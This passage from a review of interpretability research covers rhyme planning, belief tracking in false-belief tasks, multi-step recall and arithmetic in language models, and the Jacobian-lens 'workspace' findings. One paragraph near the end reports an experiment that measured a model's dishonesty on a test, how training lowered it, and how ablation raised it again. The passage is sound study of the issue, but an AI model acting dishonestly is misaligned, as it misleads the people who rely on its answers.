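The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from the Anthropic study that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote the second line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says the researchers had expected the model to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

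They traced a different process:

1. At the word "it", units for the sound of the rhyme become active.
2. At the line break, before the second line begins, these activate units for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit".
3. The "rabbit" units activate others that favour comparisons, which make the word "like" more probable.
4. At the end of the line, the "rabbit" units help produce the word itself.

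Suppressing the "rabbit" units at the line break changed the plan. The model wrote a line that ended in "habit", and the words before it changed to suit the new ending. Activating units for "green" instead led the model to write a sensible line that ended in "green", although this doesn't rhyme. Changing the same units at any other token had no effect on the final word.

The main evidence against improvisation is that the model also changed the earlier words. If it had kept "His hunger was like a starving" and changed only the last word, the units might just have been storing a rhyme for later. In 70% of cases across a sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the word the researchers had inserted. They found units for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because their substitute model missed some or because Haiku doesn't always plan.

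### When language models plan and when they improvise

Other researchers have looked for the same behaviour in open models, with mixed results. Hanna and Ameisen first tested for a much shorter plan. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant". They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The smallest always chose "a", and only the largest correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time.

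In the models, units for "accountant" were active before the article. Removing these units made "an" less likely, and strengthening them corrected many of the errors, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The effect was much weaker when the researchers stopped other units from responding, so it did not come only from a direct association between "accountant" and "an". Changing the units made almost no difference when the right article was "a", which the models seem to choose by default.

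The same models planned much less in couplets. Near the end of the second line, they typically attended to the end of the first, retrieved the rhyme sound and produced a word to fit it. Changing that sound in advance made the larger models produce the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the new line led up to the new rhyme no better than the original did, so Hanna and Ameisen found forward planning without clear backward planning. In a few couplets, the largest model did plan a short distance ahead. For example, a unit for "night" was active before the phrase "in the night".

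*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reached a more positive conclusion from 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers averaged a model's activations over many lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added the difference to the model's activations at the end of a couplet's first line. This changed the rhyme in the second line and often the words before it. For example, steering Gemma 2 9B from the "sing" rhyme to the "light" rhyme changed the end of a line about soaring from "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light".

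To measure backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, even without seeing the first line. The rest of the second line must therefore have set up the rhyme. Maar and colleagues conclude that models with at least 1 billion parameters plan.

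The two studies disagree partly because they use different tests. A line can pass the test with the missing word even if only its last few words lead up to the rhyme, as in "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen's comparison is harder to pass because they kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while it chose the last word, and that push could produce the rhyme after almost any line.

Models also differ in where they store the information. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found that probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break, and did so better in larger models of the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. But when that position was patched with activations from a poem with a different rhyme, only Gemma 3 27B changed its rhyme reliably, in up to 63% of samples. The other models, including one with 70 billion parameters, relied throughout on the rhyming word in the first line.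 Scale is therefore not enough to produce a plan at the line break, although the Gemma result rests on only five pairs of poems.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and found no sign of a plan at the line break. Patching the line break in every layer changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching. Activating units for a rhyming word at the line break almost always made the model write that word at the start of the next line instead of the end. The paper treats this as a limit on where Haiku's mechanism occurs, not as a refutation of the Haiku result. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani and Watts, 2025) found that Gemma 2 2B improvises the poem that Haiku planned. When it writes code, Gemma switches between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next.

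A model can still plan without relying on the line break, since it can use the first line's rhyming word as it writes. The evidence against planning is strongest where researchers also checked the words before the rhyme. Short-range planning seems common in open models and generally grows with scale, but only Haiku and, less directly, a few Gemma models show good evidence of choosing a complete ending before the line begins.

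### Comparison with arithmetic

Networks use parallel paths in both planning and arithmetic. To add 36 + 59, Haiku uses one path for the size of the sum and another for its last digit. The tree network climbs from several points at once, and the Sokoban network extends routes from both ends. Haiku's two paths supply different facts about a single answer, whereas the Sokoban network's paths are parts of one route or alternative routes for the same box.

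Both networks also learn shortcuts. The tree network favors points that lead to other points, a narrow rule like those in the bag of heuristics, and the Sokoban network favors continuing in a straight line. But the tree network also has a general step that it repeats in layer after layer until it reaches the root or runs out of layers, and language models seem to lack such a step when they do bare sums.

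In Gemma 2 9B, attention heads and MLPs divide the work of rhyming much as they do in arithmetic. Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry the rhyme from the end of the first line to the word being written. In four examples, patching these heads alone reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect of steering. Later MLPs turn the rhyme into scores for particular words. The resemblance to arithmetic is only in organisation. The same heads contributed little when the model planned the answer to a question, so even two kinds of planning in one model can use different parts.

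A single sum has no real counterpart to the candidate endings a model considers when it plans a rhyming line. "Rabbit" and "habit" each call for a different line, and the model writes towards one of them. The rules for 36 + 59 give some support to the wrong answer 85, but no other part of the calculation depends on 85 being a possible answer. The intended ending of a plan also determines the steps before it, whereas a sum runs from its operands to its answer.

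A short sum also doesn't require revision over time. The model produces the answer in one pass through its layers, and nothing afterwards could cause it to revise that answer. The Sokoban network, by contrast, can erase a blocked route and build another over several moves. A closer comparison from arithmetic would be a long calculation in which the model must choose what to calculate first.

The research methods have carried over better than the mechanisms. Patching, probes and ablation worked on planning, but researchers had to adapt them. Jenner and colleagues used a weaker network to find suitable partner positions, and researchers studying rhyme had to judge whole lines instead of comparing the scores of two tokens.

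The most detailed accounts of planning come from networks that are not language models. Leela can attend in every direction across the board, and the Sokoban networks aren't transformers. The tree network does predict tokens in order, but it learned only one task. None of these networks does arithmetic, so studying them can't show whether planning and arithmetic share parts. Haiku does both, but Lindsey and colleagues traced how it rhymes and how it adds separately, and did not test whether the units for one affect the other.

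## Case studies of reasoning about other people's beliefs

Psychologists use false-belief tasks to test theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. In a typical story, John puts a book in a box and leaves the room. While he is away, Mary moves the book to a basket. The reader must then say where John will look for the book when he comes back. The correct answer is the box, because John doesn't know that the book has moved. To get this right, the reader has to distinguish where John believes the book is from where it actually is.

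### Why a correct answer is hard to interpret

A model could answer "box" without representing John's belief, for example by naming the first location in the text. Researchers therefore add a control story in which John watches Mary move the book. The right answer is then "basket", so a model that always names the first location gets it wrong.

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave 41 open models 192 versions of 12 such stories. They varied which location came first and which came last, and checked whether each model assigned a higher probability to "box" or "basket" as the next word. Only 14 models' predictions depended reliably on whether John had seen the move. Average accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best models reached 74.5%, and people reached 82.7%.

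Both people and models attributed false beliefs more often after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". The verb "thinks" may hint that the belief is wrong, so a model could gain some accuracy from it without following the story. The effect in people was within the range found in the models, so the statistics of language could in principle explain it. But people were more sensitive than any model to what John had seen.

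*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the strongest models match people on many theory-of-mind tests, but that simple changes to the stories can still make them fail. A high score therefore doesn't show how a model reached its answers.

### Tags and lookbacks

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how language models track beliefs. In one of its stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. The correct answer is "coffee" if the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" if it is what she believes the bottle contains. The prompt includes the rule that characters have beliefs only about what they do or see.

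The researchers tested 15 models and chose the three that were more than 80% accurate both with and without statements about who can see whom: Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They propose that these models answer in four steps:

1. The model gives each character, object and drink a tag that records whether it came first or second of its kind.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores copies of Carla's tag and the cup's tag, which act as an address. It stores the drink's own tag beside them.
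3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model brings their tags to the last token. Attention finds the drink with the matching address and retrieves its tag, "second".
4. Attention uses this tag to find the second drink and copies the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks, because information stays where it first appeared and the model retrieves it when needed. This is a sensible way to process a story when the question comes after it.

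The best evidence is an experiment in which the model gives an answer that is wrong for both of the stories used. In the original story, Carla comes second and the answer is "coffee". In the partner story, she comes first and fills her cup with tea. The researchers patched the last token's activation from the partner story into the original. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, patching after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 test cases, because the last token already encoded the drink. Patching between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", the first drink in the original story, so the activation at those layers must have encoded "the first drink".

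A second experiment tested the addresses. The researchers reversed the order of the story's two sentences, then replaced the activation at each drink with the activation at the same word in the reversed story. When they did this in layers 33 to 38, the model named the other drink. Each drink was the same word in both stories, so the change must have come from the tags. Swapping the tags of the characters and objects had an effect only when the researchers kept the drinks' activations fixed. Otherwise, the addresses changed along with the tags in the question and still matched them.

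If the story adds that Carla can observe Bob, the model also has to attribute Bob's knowledge to her. Prakash and colleagues patched activations from a story with this kind of statement into one where the characters can't see each other. Patching the statement changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the right drink in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens did so after layer 31. Between those layers, only patching both together worked. This suggests a third lookback, in which the model uses the question to retrieve information from the statement about who can see whom. The researchers suspect that it retrieves the observed character's tag, but they could not confirm this, so they understand this step least, even though it most resembles taking another person's perspective.

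The account also has limits. With three characters, all three models could still answer when nobody saw anyone else, but none was consistently right when some characters could see others. The two-character stories also contain no false beliefs, because nobody changes a container after filling it. A character either knows what it contains or has no belief about it. The researchers found signs of the same steps in BigToM, a set of more natural stories that includes false beliefs, but they call this evidence preliminary. The tags also lay along different directions in the activations, so the models seem to use the same computation for both sets of stories but encode the tags differently.

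### Decoding and steering beliefs

Earlier work had shown that a model's activations contain information about what a character believes. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories from BigToM. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk, and Noor either sees this or doesn't. They followed each story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", and trained probes on single attention heads to tell whether the statement was true and whether the character would believe it.

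In Mistral-7B, probes on many heads could predict what was really in the pitcher. Probes on most heads could not predict Noor's belief, but those on a small group of heads in the middle layers did so with more than 80% accuracy. A probe could succeed without finding a belief, because whether Noor sees the swap is explicit in the text. A head that carries this fact and the pitcher's real contents has all the information the probe needs.

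Zhu and colleagues therefore also changed the activations. They pushed the best heads in the direction that means "true for the character, false in reality" and asked the models what the character believes, with two answers to choose from:

| Model | Character sees the change | Character doesn't see it | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, steered | 85% | 66% | 58% |
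| DeepSeek-7B | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Steering along random directions made little difference. Steering along the directions found clearly helped Mistral, which had usually answered with what was actually true. In DeepSeek, it mostly replaced one kind of error with another, and the model solved hardly any more pairs than before. Directions found on questions about beliefs also partly transferred to other questions, raising Mistral's accuracy from 30% to 40% when it had to predict what a mistaken character would do.

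Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) found in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* that language models' internal representations of other people's beliefs become more reliable in larger models and with instruction tuning, but remain sensitive to how the prompt is worded.

### Parameters sensitive to theory of mind

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for theory of mind in a model's parameters, the numbers fixed by training. They estimated which parameters most affect answers to false-belief tasks, excluded those that matter most for ordinary text, and replaced the remaining sensitive ones with average values. Changing a few parameters in every 100,000 lowered the average score of Llama 3 8B from 62% to 49% and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 67% to 43%. Changing random parameters had no such effect.

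The details suggest that this result doesn't show a small theory-of-mind module. The same changes made most models worse at repeating a passage and at MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Accuracy also fell on control stories in which nobody has a false belief. In stories about a bag whose label doesn't match its contents, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69% when the character knew what was in the bag, but only from 68.5% to 67% when the character had a false belief.

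Wu and colleagues trace the damage to rotary position encoding, a common method of giving attention heads the distance between two tokens. They found no comparable set of parameters in Jamba, a model without this encoding. The parameters therefore seem to help models find the right words in a text, which many tasks require, including false-belief stories. The reported effect is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried many settings for each model and reported the one that did the most harm.

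### General bookkeeping or something specific to minds

A model might keep track of who filled which container with the same method it uses for facts that have nothing to do with minds. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) tested part of this idea in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, using prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They applied distributed alignment search, the method used to locate the inputs to the calendar calculations, to models from the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families.

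The researchers found two separate components. The first, which they call a slot, stores a colour. Directions trained to change the colour Anna believes an object to be also changed its real colour, with 87% to 95% of their usual effect. The second, a router at the end of the question, determines whether the model reports the belief or the fact. When the researchers copied in the router's activity from a sentence about a different object in a different colour, the model switched between Anna's colour and the real one in every test, and never named the colour from the other sentence. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2-7B reduced its accuracy on questions about Anna's belief from 96% to zero.

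Belief thus has its own router, separate from the one for reality. But *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, a companion study by the same researchers, reports that directions trained on one kind of context also control others, including fiction, the past and hypothetical situations, and that belief is not handled separately from these. However, the companion study used models with about 3 billion parameters, and the first study had found that models of this size can't reliably distinguish belief from reality in their answers.

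*A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Sahin, 2026), an undergraduate thesis, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing outdated beliefs with outdated photographs in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. A photograph taken before Mary moved the book would still show it in the box, although a photograph has no mind. The same attention heads in the middle layers mattered in both cases. They seem to detect that an earlier representation no longer matches the world, while other heads in later layers retrieve the answer.

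*Mechanist* (2026) reports "belief heads" in Pythia and OLMo models that develop during training along with the ability to answer questions about beliefs. This is compatible with Sahin's result, because a head can be important for belief questions and still do general work. The photograph comparison is a good way to test whether these heads do. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) also argues against isolated skills, with evidence that models link theory of mind to pragmatic reasoning (working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words).

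Most of the evidence therefore supports the view that models use general bookkeeping to store and select beliefs. There is less evidence about how a model gets from what someone saw to what that person believes. In Steele and colleagues' tests, two people paint a cup in different colours and an observer sees only one of them. Changing which painter the observer saw changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer in 99% of cases, so the model does make this inference. But the researchers didn't locate the parts of the model that make it, so this step could still rely on a mechanism specific to reasoning about minds.

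### Comparison with arithmetic and logic

Belief tracking has little in common with the way models add. A model usually has to compute the answer to a sum because it isn't in the prompt, whereas in the story about Carla it only has to find an answer that is already there. The tags record order, but no step adds them together or needs periodic features. Prakash and colleagues mostly patched the whole residual stream, so their experiments provide little evidence about what the MLPs contribute.

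Sums with variables are a closer match to the story, because Exoo and colleagues' small network looks up the value of *b* much as these models look up Carla's drink. However, the story has no counterpart to the network's addition module.

The resemblance to logic is stronger, because the heads that find the relevant rule in a deduction also match something in the question against stored labels, and Prakash and colleagues build directly on earlier research into variable binding. Yang and colleagues found their heads for abstract patterns in a version of the same model, Llama 3 70B, but neither study tested whether the two tasks use the same heads.

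### Why social minimal pairs are hard to build

Changing one fact in a story can make the rest of it nonsense, a problem that doesn't arise when changing one number in a sum. Prakash and colleagues give the example of a BigToM story in which someone opens a gate and causes a flood. If the gate stays closed in the altered version, the flood has no cause. They wrote their own stories so they could change each character, object and drink independently.

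Many social questions also lack a single right answer. Someone who has just won a competition could be joyful, proud or relieved, and a score that compares only "joyful" with "sad" leaves out the other possibilities. Judgements about norms are even harder to score, because people disagree about them. Han and colleagues included three tasks on emotions and two on norms, but did not work out how the models perform them.

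Surface cues are another problem. Steele and colleagues asked a model with 3 billion parameters what one person thinks another believes about the colour of a cup. It was right 94% of the time when the prompt mentioned only one colour, which it could copy. When the prompt also gave the cup's true colour, accuracy fell to 28%, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 88% on this kind of question, but only 57% to 65% when the story was about a moved object, and its answers then depended heavily on which location came first.

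Researchers can remove these cues by using short, rigid stories and questions whose answers are single words from the text. But a model can answer such questions by retrieval, so researchers are most likely to find a retrieval mechanism. Working out why Mary moved the book, or whether John will mind, may need a different one.

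## Reasoning in several steps, silent and written out

Most experiments on arithmetic examine one short answer that the model produces immediately. Current models, however, often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. A finding about 44 + 22 might not carry over to a long solution, even if every step is a sum, because the model also has to pass results from one step to the next. It can do this silently, within its layers, or by writing a result down and reading it again.

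### Two facts in a row

A model can complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" in two steps, going from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, although "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer. Researchers call this two-hop recall. A model might instead have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues open their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku with an example of multi-step reasoning.

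Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tried to exclude such shortcuts. They generated 82,020 questions like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the silent step is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. For each of six Llama and Pythia models, they dropped the questions the model could still answer with "Imagine" or "the performer of" removed. They then compared questions the model got right with those it got wrong despite knowing both facts separately.

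To find out when Lennon appears, they copied the activation at "Imagine" into another prompt that leads the model to describe what the activation represents. This produced the intermediate name in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had answered correctly. On questions that Llama 2 7B got right, the name first appeared around layer 9 of 32 on average, and the final answer first appeared at the last token around layer 16. In between, mostly in the middle layers, information passed from "Imagine" to the last token.

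The late stage is similar to the one in arithmetic. In all six models, when the answer was right, the predicted word ranked first in the outputs of MLPs more often than in those of attention blocks. But the model completes the first step at an earlier token, and adding two numbers has no corresponding step.

The order of the steps may explain why models fail some questions even when they can answer each part. If a model identifies Lennon only after the layers that could supply facts about him, it can't retrieve his spouse's name. Biran and colleagues tested this by "back-patching", which means taking an activation from a later layer, inserting it at the same token in an earlier layer, and letting the model continue. For 32% to 66% of the failed questions, at least one patch produced the right answer.

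These figures show what is possible rather than how often lateness causes failures, because a model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of layers to try, and a case counted as a success if any one pair worked. The direct evidence on lateness is also mixed. In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate name appeared about three layers later in failures than in successes, but in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B it appeared slightly earlier.

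Shortcuts also make models seem better at multi-step reasoning than they are. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of multi-step reasoning (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), describes an experiment in which performance fell by nearly a factor of three when the researchers removed direct shortcuts.

### Sums of three numbers

A sum like 42 + 20 + 15 also has an intermediate result, 62, which the model could compute at the token "20" and pass on, much as it identifies Lennon at "Imagine". Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) found in *All for One* that Llama 3 8B can add such numbers without doing this.

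They restricted the model in three stages:

1. After the first 15 layers, they replaced each token's activation with its average over other sums that have the same token in the same place. The activation at "20" then still identifies the number 20 but contains no information about the 42.
2. In the next two layers, only the last token could receive information from the other tokens in the sum.
3. In the remaining 15 layers, no token could.

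With these restrictions, the model still solved 99.5% of the three-number additions it could solve without them. It can't have done so by computing 62 at the "20". Five of the 64 attention heads in the two middle layers were enough for 95.5% accuracy, and three of those five each attended to a different operand. This extends the pattern from two-number sums, where separate heads fetch separate operands.

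Mamidanna and colleagues contrast this result with two-hop recall and suggest that the model does not hop between layers when it adds. Their evidence does not establish this, because the last token still has 15 layers in which the model could find the partial sum, 62, and then add 15 to it. In their main experiments, they looked for the final answer at that token but not for the partial sum.

One possible reason for the difference from two-hop recall is that a model can't safely add as it reads. If a multiplication sign follows "42 + 20", 62 is the wrong thing to compute, whereas "the performer of Imagine" identifies one person whatever comes next.

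In a more capable model and a harder problem, intermediate results do appear in order. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". At the last token, 21 became prominent about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only near the end. When they replaced one of these values with another, the answer changed only if they intervened at about the depth where that value had appeared. Opus therefore does this calculation in steps across its layers, at a single token. The brackets and the multiplication impose an order on the steps, whereas a model could in principle add three numbers at once.

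### A shared workspace

Gurnee and colleagues found these values with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer, it averages over a thousand texts how a small change in the residual stream at one token affects the final residual stream at that token and all later ones:

J = average of ∂(final residual stream) / ∂(residual stream at this layer)

Multiplying an activation by J and converting the result into token scores gives a list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. Each word in the vocabulary thus has its own direction in the residual stream. A median of about 25 of these directions are clearly active at a token, and they account for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations.

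Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this small set of active concepts to the global workspace in a theory of the human brain, a limited store that many specialised processes can read. The paper gives the example of a person who can describe and reason about an image that comes to mind, but doesn't notice the brain activity that adjusts their posture.

To test whether a model uses these directions, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged two concepts:

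h → h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here h is the activation, the columns of V are the directions for the two words, c holds the activation's coordinates along them, and σ swaps the two coordinates. The part of h perpendicular to both directions stays the same. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" with "ant" changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop questions, these swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

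Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the model's depth, so the model seems to use "spider" before it has worked out the number of legs. This makes it less likely that the "spider" direction simply contained some of the answer 8.

The same kind of swap also works on arithmetic and planning. When Sonnet 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, replacing the intermediate value 21 with 63 made its top answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 made it 70, which is 63 + 7. In each case, the model applied the correct remaining steps to the new value. In a couplet, replacing the planned rhyme "fight" with "light" changed the word before it from "coming" to "morning".

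This is good evidence that recall, arithmetic and planning store some intermediate results in a common format, though the operations that produce those results may differ. In the same calculation, swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, which suggests that the model adds them outside the workspace and only the result, 21, enters it. The neurons that researchers have identified in single sums could therefore operate largely outside the workspace.

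A broader test also points to a difference between numbers and other content. Gurnee and colleagues applied the same swap to several questions about one thing, such as the capital, language and continent of France. Swapping countries produced the right new answer in 42 of 48 trials, but swapping number words did so in none of 48 at normal strength. Models may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or represent them along directions different from those for the number words.

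Silent calculation also seems to compete with other content for space. The researchers asked a model to copy a sentence while concentrating on two unrelated things. Citrus fruits and farm animals appeared at the same token 46% of the time, close to the 53% expected by chance. A concept and an arithmetic problem shared a token only 9% of the time, compared with 29% expected by chance.

The workspace matters most when a model has to build on something it has inferred. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about facts, but with the strongest version of this ablation, its accuracy on two-hop questions fell to almost zero.

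Kean and Boix-Adsera found a subspace of one or two dimensions for logic whose removal ruined judgements of validity but largely spared multiplication. This can be reconciled with the workspace result if the workspace has separate directions for separate contents, since removing a direction that encodes "valid" need not disturb one that encodes 42. Kean and Boix-Adsera describe the two lines of research as complementary. They also found that the separation between logic and other tasks fades in late layers. In Qwen3-8B, a two-dimensional subspace optimised only for logic was also enough, from layer 26 onwards, to distinguish sentences from lists of made-up words and, from layer 30, to do a memory task.

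The Jacobian lens gives an incomplete picture of the workspace because it has directions only for concepts that are single tokens and doesn't show how active concepts relate to one another. Gurnee and colleagues studied Anthropic's production models and left open whether smaller models, like those in most of the detailed work on arithmetic, have an equally rich workspace.

### Writing the steps out

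A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take silently. Pan and colleagues cite a proof that a constant-depth transformer can't solve problems in which the number of unavoidable sequential steps grows with input length.

Writing out the steps gets around this limit. Once a model has written "4 + 17 = 21", the 21 enters the first layer as an ordinary token, and the model can use every layer for the next step. Back-patching artificially does something similar by copying a result from a late layer into an early one. Biran and colleagues expect written reasoning to be far more effective in practice.

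The workspace experiments support this explanation. Removing the most active directions harmed Sonnet 4.5's performance on mathematical word problems much less when it wrote out its solutions than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model writes down what it would otherwise have to hold internally.

Attention heads carry written results forward to later steps. Pan and colleagues describe "iteration heads", which Cabannes and colleagues identified in 2024. These heads attend to the model's earlier output and retrieve the latest intermediate result. In a counting task, for example, such a head attends to "Step 4" when the model is about to write "Step 5". Dutta and colleagues studied a Llama 2 model on questions that require several steps through a system of categories, and also found heads in early layers that move information between tokens.

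A long solution may contain dozens of numbers, and the model has to find the one it needs. In this respect, written arithmetic resembles the logic problems in which attention heads first locate the relevant rule.

The written steps are not a reliable record of what the model computed. Pan and colleagues report that models can still reach correct answers when the worked examples in a prompt contain invalid reasoning, as long as the examples have a coherent structure. Claude 3.5 Haiku also described its own computation incorrectly when it said it carried the 1.

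Researchers can test whether a step matters by changing it. If a model has written "4 + 17 = 21", they could replace the 21 with 22 and let the model continue. A final answer of 51 would show that the model relied on the written number. An answer of 49 would suggest that it had recalculated the sum or had already worked out the result silently.

Pan and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 benchmarks in which prompting models to reason step by step brought large gains mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic, with much smaller or negative effects elsewhere. In a planning task with stacked blocks, step-by-step prompting helped only when the examples in the prompt closely resembled the test problem. These results concern prompting, so they may not hold for models trained to reason at length, but they suggest caution about applying findings about written mathematical reasoning to questions about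 facts or people.

### What training changes

Circuits found in a model before further training may explain little about its later behaviour if that training creates new mechanisms for reasoning in several steps. More of the earlier findings should still hold if the training mostly changes when the model uses mechanisms it already has.

Pan and colleagues describe small transformers that learned two-hop reasoning from scratch through grokking, the delayed generalisation also seen in modular addition. The transformers generalised sooner when the training data contained more inferred facts for each basic fact, but even then they had lasting trouble with the second hop on unfamiliar material.

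Fine-tuning can also change the procedure a pretrained model follows. In another experiment in the survey, pretrained models guessed a plausible answer when the prompt contained distracting facts. After fine-tuning, they first retrieved the intermediate entity and then used it to find the answer. The experiment doesn't show whether fine-tuning created this procedure or made the models use one they already had.

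Gurnee and colleagues found the workspace in a base model, which has learned only to predict text and has not yet been trained as an assistant. They found that later training changed what appears in it. They also trained Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles when someone interrupted its work with a question. On tasks without interruptions, the model's average dishonesty score in one test then fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the workspace directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22.

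In this case, training changed behaviour largely by putting different content into an existing structure. But the experiment was about honesty, and learning to solve long problems might depend more on new mechanisms.

### What a circuit for one sum can explain

Suppose a model solves a word problem in 50 written steps, each with one short calculation. A circuit for single calculations helps explain how the model completes "21 * 2 =" once those numbers are written out. It can also help predict errors, such as answers that are off by exactly 10. Rare errors matter more in a long solution. If each calculation is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, all 50 will be right only about 61% of the time, unless the model corrects its mistakes.

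Noticing a mistake can depend on a different mechanism, such as the comparison of digits that small models used to check worked solutions.

The circuit also doesn't explain how the model chooses which numbers to add. Mamidanna and colleagues tested their restricted version of Llama 3 8B on two-number additions in several formats. The full model was at least 99.8% accurate on all three in the table, which gives the share of its correct answers that the restricted version reproduced:

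| Format | Share reproduced |
|---|---|
| "The sum of A and B is" | 100% |
| A story about John's and Jane's cookies | 0.5% |
| A short Python program | 0.1% |

The restricted model can't combine information from different tokens in its first 15 layers. Its failure on the story suggests that the full model uses those layers to relate the numbers to John, Jane and the question before doing any addition.

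A model can also get these relations wrong even when its arithmetic is correct. Pan and colleagues describe models that solved multi-step problems silently by treating every operation as if the order of its operands didn't matter. This worked when the problems followed a fixed template, but performance collapsed when the researchers shuffled the premises. A model that reads "Jane took 5 of John's 12 apples" and computes 5 − 12 may still subtract correctly, so studying its subtraction circuit would not explain the mistake.

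## Arguments about which domain to study

Researchers who accept the same experimental results still disagree about what to study next. Some want to explain simple tasks such as arithmetic completely before moving on. Others would go straight to the behaviour that worries them, even if they can explain only part of it. In December 2025, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind publicly gave up complete explanation as its main goal, and other researchers defended that goal in response.

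### Testing tools on problems with known answers

Arithmetic can show researchers when their tools mislead them, as Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, argued in his earlier advice about "easy mode".

Research on group operations supports Nanda's argument, because two later papers corrected one he had co-written. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda said, "I think I believe the third paper, but I'm not entirely sure". Other teams could find these mistakes because the networks were so small. An equally wrong account of how a large language model tracks beliefs might go uncorrected for much longer.

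However, knowing the right answer to a task doesn't reveal how a network finds it. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection from the Alignment Research Center, contains networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that learned tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. For lists of two numbers, *x* and *y*, ARC built a perfect network by hand. After reading both numbers, its two neurons hold:

neuron A = max(0, y − x)

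neuron B = max(0, x − y)

The first position's score is A minus B, and the second's is B minus A. For the list 3, 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0, so the first position scores 2 and the second scores −2. The network correctly chooses the 3. A trained network with ten parameters works in nearly the same way and makes a mistake on about one in 13,000 lists. ARC calculated that error rate from the weights, without running the network on thousands of examples.

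ARC uses calculations of this kind to judge explanations. Listing every case would not be good enough for deeper networks, because the number of cases grows exponentially with depth. ARC therefore counts, in bits, how much checking an explanation requires and how much it leaves unexplained. In a full explanation, the total is no larger than the amount of selection that training applied to the network. The total for the ten-parameter network is about 40 bits, which plausibly meets this standard.

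The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next one it seriously attempted has 432 parameters and finds the second-largest of ten numbers 95.3% of the time. ARC's researchers worked out roughly what five of its 16 neurons do, but most of the others have denser connections. The researchers could not predict the network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as they could measure it by running the network on random examples.

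ARC argues that researchers who hope to explain a model with billions of parameters probably need to make tiny networks easy to explain first. But someone could equally take the result as a reason to give up on complete explanations, since even a tiny network can be hard to explain fully.

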